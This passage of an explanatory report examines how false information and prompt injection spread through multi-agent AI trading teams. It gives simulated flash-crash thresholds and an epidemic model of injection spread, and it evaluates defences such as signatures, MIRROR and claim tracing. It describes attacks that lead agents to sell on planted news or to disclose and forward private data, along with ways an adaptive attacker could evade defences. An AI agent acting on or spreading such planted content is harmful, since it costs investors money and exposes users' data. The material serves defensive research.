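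| Microsoft's accusation test, 2026 | Yes | Yes | None reported |

The 2013 tweet most resembles source poisoning. Attackers took over the news agency's genuine account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and automated systems traded on it before anyone had checked it. Investors who held on through a brief fall lost nothing, though, so a fall in market value doesn't measure what investors lost.

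Knight Capital lost its own money when a deployment error reactivated code that the firm had stopped using years before. Its system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Nobody had deceived the system, but the firm's controls did not stop the orders from reaching the market. A team of agents acting on a false report would also need controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market.

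A real case of communication poisoning might never reach a public list, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Wang and Saxena point out that losses from a corrupted memory look like ordinary market noise, and that agent failures have no shared classification system. They also cite an index of deployed agents showing that developers publish little about safety.

Current models would still act on some of the old hoaxes. Wang and Saxena showed four of them, with some details adapted, to three models that each managed a small shareholding. All three models sold all their shares every time they were shown the Emulex press release. When shown the 2013 tweet, DeepSeek-v4-flash sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini-3.5-flash in 96%, while GPT-5.6-luna almost always held and usually responded that the claim needed confirmation.

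Gemini's result depended on whether the item named Barack Obama. The researchers had replaced his name with "the President", and when they restored it, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event instead of evaluating the claim, and recall wouldn't help against a new hoax.

### How prices carry a falsehood to another firm

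Suppose several firms believe a false story that a company has lost a contract, and they sell its shares, which lowers the price. Another firm's agents have never exchanged messages with those firms, but its market analyst now reports the fall.

That report can look like independent support for the story. In the earlier example, one analyst's report of a lost contract put the odds at 3:1, or 75%. If the coordinator treats the falling price as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds become 9:1, or 90%. But if the price fell only because other firms had believed the same story, the fall is not new evidence and the probability should stay at 75%. A sceptical analyst could also no longer object that the price hadn't moved.

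A sale by one ordinary investor rarely moves a price enough for this to matter. Wang and Saxena simulated a market to find out how many agents it would take. Their share is worth $100, and traders who know this buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price falls below it. If other investors sell s shares per second, the price should settle when the two flows match:

**fall in dollars = s / 80**

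Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 per second, which gives a fall of $2.50, or 2.5%. The simulation gave 2.6%.

In the simulation, 400 agents held 300 shares each, again 120,000 in total, and each agent made a decision once every four minutes. The researchers published a false headline that a regulator was investigating the company, and about 14 in 15 agents received it. If every agent had sold within four minutes, they would have sold 500 shares per second and the price would have fallen about 6%. On average, the price fell about 9.6% at its lowest point, probably because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and some orders arrived close together.

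The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The trading pause that US exchanges use never started in the 300 runs that tested it with 200 or 400 agents. The rule for starting it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price.

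Agents can also make a price fall worse without seeing any false news. A large sale from outside the group lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall reached 17.3%, because they tended to sell once they were losing money. With Gemini agents it reached 10.8%, and with GPT-5.6-luna agents it stayed at 9.2%, because that model never traded on price changes alone. When agents had automatic orders to sell after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks cut the price by more than half, as each wave of sales triggered the next.

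These runs test the two halves of the process separately: agents that sell on a false story, and agents that sell on a falling price. The closest test of both together sent the headline to only half of the 400 agents. The market crashed in all 30 runs, compared with 93% of runs when the headline reached nearly all of 200 agents. About as many agents were deceived in both cases, so adding agents that saw only the price made little difference to how often the market crashed. But the crash rate was already so close to 100% that the comparison couldn't have shown much of an increase.

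### How many agents would a real crash need?

The thresholds depend on details that real markets may not share. When agents made decisions at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. To check the method, GPT-5.6-luna made each decision live instead of following its earlier pattern, and the market crashed just as often.

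The simulated share was also thinly traded. In markets up to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to depth. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each would have to hold $30,000 of the same share, and all would have to follow the same model's decisions. If the number kept rising in proportion, crashing a market 100 times deeper would take 30,000 agents holding $900 million of one share.

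The simulated agents also worked alone rather than in teams. Models still sold on bad news when a prompt imitated a team's reports, but this didn't test a real team. Sua and colleagues found that a coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far as the deceived analyst's, so in a market of real teams, more of them might have to be deceived to cause a crash.

### When does one compromised agent start an outbreak?

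Messages can spread more like a disease. Wang and Saxena estimate how far a harmful message would travel with a standard model of epidemics. Suppose each message has k readers, and each reader follows it and passes it on with probability p. The average number of new agents that one compromised agent affects is:

**R = kp**

If R is 1 or less, the spread eventually dies out, except in the special case where every agent passes the message to exactly one other. If R is above 1, it may continue indefinitely, but it can still die out by chance in the early steps. Call the probability of dying out q. For that to happen, each reader must either ignore the message, with probability 1 − p, or pass it on and start a chain that later dies out, with probability pq. All k readers must do one or the other, so:

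**q = (1 − p + pq)^k**

The chance of an outbreak is 1 − q, where q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For example, with two readers and p = 0.6, R is 1.2 and the solutions are 1 and 0.44, so the chance of an outbreak is 56%.

For p, the researchers used published success rates for prompt injection.

| Model and success rate | Readers needed for R above 1 | Outbreak chance, 10 readers | Outbreak chance, 20 readers |
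|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 97% | Over 99% |

These rates probably overestimate p, as Wang and Saxena acknowledge, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may not pass it on. If only half passed it on, Claude's p would fall to 5.35% and it would take 19 readers instead of 10 to push R above 1.

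The rates also concern instructions, not false facts. When Wang and Saxena showed three models the false headline about a regulator, GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77% of decisions and the other two sold every time. If agents repeated false claims as often as they acted on them, two readers would be enough for the claims to spread. Nobody measured how often agents repeated them, so the estimate could be too high or too low for communication poisoning.

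The model also assumes that readers respond independently, but twelve of the fifteen trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed used models from the GPT-4 family. If a given message has a 10.7% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none, the chance of an outbreak with 20 readers is 10.7% instead of 85%. But a message that works would reach everyone, and an attacker could keep trying new messages until one worked.

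Finally, the model assumes that there are always new agents to reach, but a portfolio team of seven soon runs out. With six readers and Claude's rate, R is 0.64, so there is no lasting outbreak. The average number of agents affected, including the first, is at most 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), or about 2.8. Even below the threshold, one compromised agent could therefore affect almost two others on average, which may be enough to change the decision of a team of seven.

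In a Microsoft Research test, each agent that received a certain message disclosed private data and forwarded the message to one other agent. The message reached all six agents in the group and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. Because each message had only one reader, R, the average number of agents to which each recipient spreads the message, couldn't exceed 1. The test therefore doesn't show that an outbreak would grow in a larger network.

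The formula suits messages better than prices, although Wang and Saxena define k to include the agents that read a price. Thousands of agents may read the same price, so R would be very large even for a small p. But in their simulated market, one agent's sale of 300 shares initially moves the price of a $100 share by only about 12 cents, too little to make most others sell. A crash through prices needs many agents to sell at nearly the same time, whereas a false message can start with one agent.

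## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A message between agents can be authentic and still false, so a team needs separate checks on who sent it and on whether it is true. Checks on the sender can be almost perfect within their limits, but checks on truth accept some false messages and block some true ones. Blocking a true message can cost an investor nearly as much as believing a false one.

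### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the news analyst's software holds a private key (a secret number) and the coordinator's software holds the matching public key. Before sending a report, the analyst's software computes a digest, a short code that changes if any character of the report changes. It combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The coordinator's software uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the report.

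If an attacker changes "3%" to "12%" in transit, the signature check fails, and the attacker can't make a new valid signature without the private key. An attacker could still resend last week's genuine report, so the signed text should include a date or a running number.

Ordinary encryption may not be enough when messages pass through an outside service. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that such a service often decrypts messages legitimately before forwarding them, so it could also change them. They prefer signatures where a key-management system already exists. Without one, somebody has to issue, store and replace a key for every agent, which is awkward when different firms run the agents. Agents also tend to leak their working text, so the key should probably stay in ordinary software that the language model can't read.

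### Sending a message by several routes

Lun and colleagues designed MIRROR, which protects messages without keys. The sender transmits the same message by several routes, such as different network providers, and the recipient accepts it only if most of the copies match. This is a majority vote on copies of one message rather than on several agents' opinions.

With five routes, three carry the full message and its digest, and two carry only the digest. The recipient accepts a digest if at least three of the five routes deliver it, and a route that delivers nothing counts as a missing vote. The recipient then takes the message from any full copy that matches the accepted digest. An attacker who controls two routes can send an altered message with a matching digest on both, but the recipient still accepts the original digest because it arrives on the other three. At least one of those three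 also carries the full original message, since only two of the five routes carry the digest alone.

Suppose an attacker corrupts each route independently with a probability of 10%. Three routes fail if the attacker corrupts two or all three of them:

**3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028**

That is 2.8%. Five routes fail only if the attacker corrupts at least three, which happens 0.9% of the time.

A shared weakness reduces or removes this benefit. If all five routes run through one provider that the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into, the method fails 10% of the time. If the routes are otherwise independent, a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes all five raises the failure rate from 0.9% to 2.8%.

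Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider carry a majority of the routes. For example, five routes could be split two, two and one among three providers. But any two of those providers together still carry a majority, so the five routes are only as safe as three independent ones. If each provider has a 10% chance of a break-in, the method fails 2.8% of the time.

The researchers tested MIRROR with five routes on exam questions and programming tasks, against their own version of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every programming task in teams built with AutoGen. With MIRROR, it never succeeded while the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes. In the test that varied the number of compromised routes, the attack always succeeded once the attacker controlled three or more.

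Lun and colleagues say that this sharp change follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The protection depends on routes failing independently, but the test doesn't show whether real routes would, because all its routes shared one underlying system. The team also didn't measure how much delay the extra copies add.

The runs without a defence also suggest that rearranging the team is not a dependable substitute for one. On exam questions, the attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against an AutoGen chain and 83.7% against a fully connected team, but in the original Agent-in-the-Middle experiments the chain was more vulnerable.

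Signatures and MIRROR both depend on an honest sender. A compromised news analyst can correctly sign a false message and send identical copies by every route.

### Tracing each claim to its origin

A false claim often arrives in a report that is mostly true. A filter that accepts or rejects whole messages must then either discard good information or let the lie through. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built software that sits between the agents and handles each claim separately:

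1. A language model splits each message into single claims. "The company won a large contract, so we expect 12%" becomes one claim about the contract and another about the return.
2. The software compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also stores where each claim came from, when it arrived, and which other claims it supports or contradicts.
3. Claims that follow from the confirmed ones go through, and claims that contradict them do not. Anything else counts as uncertain.
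4. If the software has blocked a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and requests a new version. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the contradicted claims and forwards the rest.

The operator chooses one of three modes for handling uncertain claims. The fast mode forwards them with a warning label, the balanced mode checks only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict mode checks them all. For these checks, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base they had built.

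They tested the software on teams that were built with three toolkits and worked on data analysis, mathematics and science questions. In each test they inserted one false claim, either stated plainly or written in one of two more persuasive forms. The table gives averages across all these tests. A result is usable if the team finished the task without adopting the false claim. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

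| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim tracing, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
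| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The filter for whole messages kept the false claim out of most results, but usually by stopping the team from finishing. Claim tracing avoided that problem. The strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as the fast mode and produced usable results only five percentage points more often.

These averages somewhat overstate how well the defences work, because they include the plain form of the claim, which rarely worked even against undefended teams. Across the two persuasive forms alone, the fast mode kept the claim out of 86% of results and the strict mode 93%, while self-review fell to 6%. The weakest results came from teams built with the LangGraph toolkit, in which a supervisor directs the other agents. Against one persuasive form, each of the three modes kept the claim out of 77% of those teams' results, so extra checking did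 not help.

Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues switched it off and left the other steps running, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without any defence. The team of agents still used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended one. When the researchers instead removed the step that splits messages into claims, 40% of results were free of the false claim.

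Trading would probably be harder than these tasks. If a planted story reports a contract the company supposedly won this morning, the record is unlikely to support or contradict it, and a knowledge base may not mention it. The coordinator would then receive the claim with a warning label.

Mistakenly confirming a lie would be worse, because the software would then let repetitions of it through and block true reports that contradicted it. In a comparison with human judgements, the small model that matches claims to the record wrongly approved only 2.3% of unsupported claims. But those errors made up a fifth of all the claims it approved, so it evidently approved very few.

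The stored origins could also help with copied reports. In the earlier example of the lost contract, a coordinator that traced all three reports to the same analyst could count them as one.

### Scoring messages by a model's attention

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) use a language model's attention weights to judge whether a message is sound. These are numbers the model gives to each word it reads, and they affect how much the word contributes to what the model writes next. The model calculates many sets of these weights in parallel, each in a unit called an attention head.

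Their method first takes the geometric mean of the weights that a head gives to the words in a message. For two words with weights of 0.01 and 0.04, this is the square root of 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.02. Each head appears in every layer of the model, so the method averages over the layers to get one number per head. The model they used, Llama 3.1 8B, yields 32 numbers, a₁ to a₃₂, which go into this formula:

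**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁a₁ + … + c₃₂a₃₂))**

The result, p, is the estimated probability that the message has a particular fault. The constants b and c₁ to c₃₂ come from fitting the formula to examples. The system uses six versions of the formula, one each for factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. If any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

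He and colleagues tested the system on teams that answered questions or wrote programs while under four kinds of attack. It flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages. In runs without an attack where the team answered correctly, it flagged 7% to 10% of messages. A language model asked directly to rate each message caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones and took about 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for the system.

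The factual score, which matters most for communication poisoning, is the weakest of the six. On the researchers' own examples, it caught 91% of factual errors but also flagged 33% of messages that had none. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 reports were false, it would catch about nine of them and also flag about 327 of the 990 true ones. He et al. therefore send doubtful cases to another model that can search the web. This should reduce the false alarms, but a search could also return the planted article, which would then seem to confirm the false report. A planted story that is relevant, clear and well written would probably pass the other five tests.

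The system also removes an agent after flagging more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this rule removed every compromised agent and no honest one. But a compromised analyst that reported honestly on most days and lied only before a large trade would never reach 80%.

### Settling conflicts before sharing

Wan and colleagues, who found that teams often answer correctly while keeping false facts, also designed a remedy called ReGround. It verifies doubtful statements before the team can use them:

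1. It withholds the team's shared information, which may already contain falsehoods, and looks for two agents whose own evidence conflicts.
2. The remaining agents supply evidence for or against each side, and the agent with less support becomes a suspect. The system repeats this search several times.
3. It compares each suspect's evidence with that of agents outside the list of suspects, and picks the least reliable one.
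4. It splits the shared information into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted agents' evidence supports.
5. The team answers the question from the remaining facts and the trusted agents' evidence.

This table compares ordinary teams with teams that used ReGround. The figures are averages over seven models and three sets of medical and disaster-response questions. The ReGround column is calculated from the published results.

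| Measure | Ordinary team | With ReGround |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the unreliable agent | 14.3% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness of the final information | 43.1% | 73.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.7% | 73.6% |

ReGround improved all three measures for every model and question set, but it still picked the wrong agent about 42% of the time. Each of these tests had exactly one unreliable agent, which made that agent easier to find. ReGround raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8% when several agents had misleading information, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the researchers spread the misleading information across the agents.

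Delaying shared information until agents have discussed their own evidence is simpler and may provide part of the benefit. Wan and colleagues showed agents this information either before or after that discussion. Showing it before helped little when it was accurate and consistently did harm when it was false. In the portfolio team, the fundamentals analyst could therefore finish its own estimate before reading the news report.

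ReGround can detect a conflict only if another agent has relevant evidence, so it may miss a false report on a subject that only one analyst covers.

### Weighing agreement among sources

TrustTrade, the trading system that Li and colleagues built, creates overlapping evidence on purpose. Several agents running on different models research the same subject separately, and the system gives more weight to claims on which they agree. It first calculates how similar two claims are:

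**s = λ × text similarity + (1 − λ) × e^(−|x − x′|/σ)**

Here x and x′ are the numbers in the two claims. The setting σ determines how quickly a difference between them reduces the score, and λ balances the wording against the numbers. The system groups claims from different agents if they are similar enough, and then scores each group:

**score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion**

Support is the share of agents that made a claim in the group, cohesion is the average similarity within the group, and α sets the balance between the two.

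For example, suppose three agents estimate a share's return at 3%, 4% and 12%. Let λ and α both be 0.5, σ be two percentage points and the text similarity be 0.9. The first two estimates have a similarity of 0.75 and the support of two of the three agents, so their group scores 0.71. The 12% estimate is too different to join the group and only one agent supports it, so the system gives it less weight.

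Now suppose all three agents read the same planted article and report 12%. Their similarity is 0.95, their support is 1, and the group scores 0.98. The false estimate scores higher than the honest ones did because the formula measures agreement, not whether the agents used separate sources.

Li and colleagues tested the system in ordinary trading, without an attacker. On three technology shares in the first quarter of 2024, filtering by agreement raised the average return from about 10% to 26%. But the largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%. In a separate test, from 1 January to 18 February 2026, the full system made each day's decisions using only information available at the time. It had higher returns and lower risk than the single models it was compared with. These results may show that filtering by agreement helps against ordinary noise, but they don't measure protection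 from planted information.

Li and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard correct evidence that only a minority of agents have found, especially when the market changes quickly or few sources cover a subject. For example, it could discard an early report of a real contract because the report looks just like a false one.

### Comparing a report with the tool record

Some false reports contradict information the agent has just looked up, as when the risk agent in Rahman and colleagues' money-transfer system understated a customer's risk. Their defence, IntegrityGuard, compares an agent's report with the record of what its tools returned. This can expose a compromised agent even when no other agent has the correct answer.

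When attackers corrupted the context that several agents shared, IntegrityGuard cut the attack success rate from 70.67% to 4.67%. It was much less effective against one compromised specialist, where the rate fell only from 58% to 25.33%, possibly because a specialist's report includes judgements, which can't be checked against tool records. In both cases, the share of harmless requests that the system handled correctly fell to about 67%.

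The comparison also wouldn't expose a planted article, because the news analyst's tool record would contain the article and an honest report of it would match that record.

### What false alarms cost

Whether a defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of requests under attack, b the reduction in attack success, and d the increase in the share of harmless requests that go wrong. If a successful attack costs H and a mishandled harmless request costs C, the defence reduces total losses when:

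**q × b × H > (1 − q) × d × C**

Suppose attackers target 1% of requests to the money-transfer system. Against corrupted shared context, b is 0.66 and d is at most 0.33, so IntegrityGuard is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 50 times as much harm as mishandling a harmless request. Against one compromised specialist, b is only about 0.33, so the attack would have to do about 100 times as much harm. Sending a customer's savings to a thief could easily meet either condition, because a mishandled harmless request is usually just delayed, but a smaller loss might not.

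The defence based on attention scores does less well on the same test. In one set of physics questions, misinformation raised the error rate of a fully connected team from 39.6% to 63.9%. With the defence, the error rate was 46.8% under attack and 42.6% in clean runs. The defence therefore prevented 17.1 errors per 100 attacked questions but caused 3 per 100 clean ones. If all errors are equally harmful, it helps only when attackers target more than about 15% of questions. He and colleagues' table shows that accuracy in clean runs fell by more than 2% in several tests, although they say the loss was below 2% throughout.

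False alarms are especially expensive in investing, because surprising reports are valuable when they are true. In the worked example, blocking the news analyst's estimate of 12% cuts the holding from 44% to 28%. This saves 0.27% of wealth a year if the estimate is false, but costs 0.20% a year if it is true and 44% is the right holding. A filter that blocks 91% of false reports and 33% of true ones would save more than it costs only if more than about 21% of surprising reports like this one were false.

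Pausing the trade is much cheaper than discarding the report. On $1 million, a cost of 0.20% a year comes to about $8 per trading day, so a team could afford to wait a day while a person checks the source. The main danger is that the price could move during the wait, as it often does after genuine news.

False alarm rates can also vary between teams. Lun and colleagues had a language model judge messages and block suspicious ones. On the same set of programming tasks, it blocked 44.2% of harmless outputs in teams built with the CAMEL toolkit and none in teams built with AutoGen. In a separate test with commercial software, this judge used 35 times as many tokens as a team without a defence, while MIRROR used no extra tokens.

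Defences can also make agents less willing to work together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) tested safety instructions and artificial memories of safely handling malicious requests. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions, but they also tended to reduce cooperation on harmless tasks. A coordinator that depends on its analysts would lose the benefit of their work if it became too suspicious of them.

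### Attackers who adapt

The tests of MIRROR, claim tracing, attention scores, ReGround and TrustTrade described here did not include an attacker who changed tactics to get around the defence. Lun and colleagues used an attacker with a fixed set of routes, and Xie and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks from their study. The main ReGround tests used false evidence that was fixed in advance.

He and colleagues discuss attackers who disguise their messages or behave well at first, but did not test either kind. They argue that an attacker couldn't optimise messages against the trust scores without access to the system. This may be too optimistic, because the scores come from a publicly available model and the researchers released their code and examples. An attacker could practise on a copy, much as the insider in Ju and colleagues' study practised on a model that imitated the other agents.

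MIRROR might also be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. The tested version stops using routes that disagree with the majority or respond too late. Lun and colleagues point out that an attacker who can do nothing to honest routes except slow them down might get MIRROR to drop them until the compromised routes form a majority.

Signatures are less exposed to this problem because they remain secure even if the attacker knows exactly how they work. The attacker would still have to steal a key, compromise the sender, or deceive it with a false source.

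### Which routes each defence covers

Combining defences helps most when they cover different routes of entry. For example, signatures and checks against tool records would protect against altered messages and some compromised agents, but would do almost nothing against poisoned sources. For those, the team needs evidence from a different source. In the table, "with other evidence" means the defence can work only if the team has separate information that conflicts with the falsehood. Some entries, including all those for TrustTrade, are inferred from the defence's design and have not been tested under attack.

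| Defence | Altered message | Compromised agent | Poisoned source | Corrupted shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Yes | No | No | Only changes made after signing |
| MIRROR | Yes, if most routes are honest | No | No | No |
| Claim tracing | With other evidence | With other evidence | With other evidence | Keeps unconfirmed claims out of the trusted record |
| Attention scores | Partly | Partly | Weak on factual errors | Unclear |
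| ReGround | With other evidence | With other evidence | With other evidence | With other evidence |
| TrustTrade | With other evidence | With other evidence | Only if the agents use separate sources | Only if the agents don't share the memory |
| IntegrityGuard | If it checks the report as delivered | Partly | No | Yes, when the tool record is accurate |
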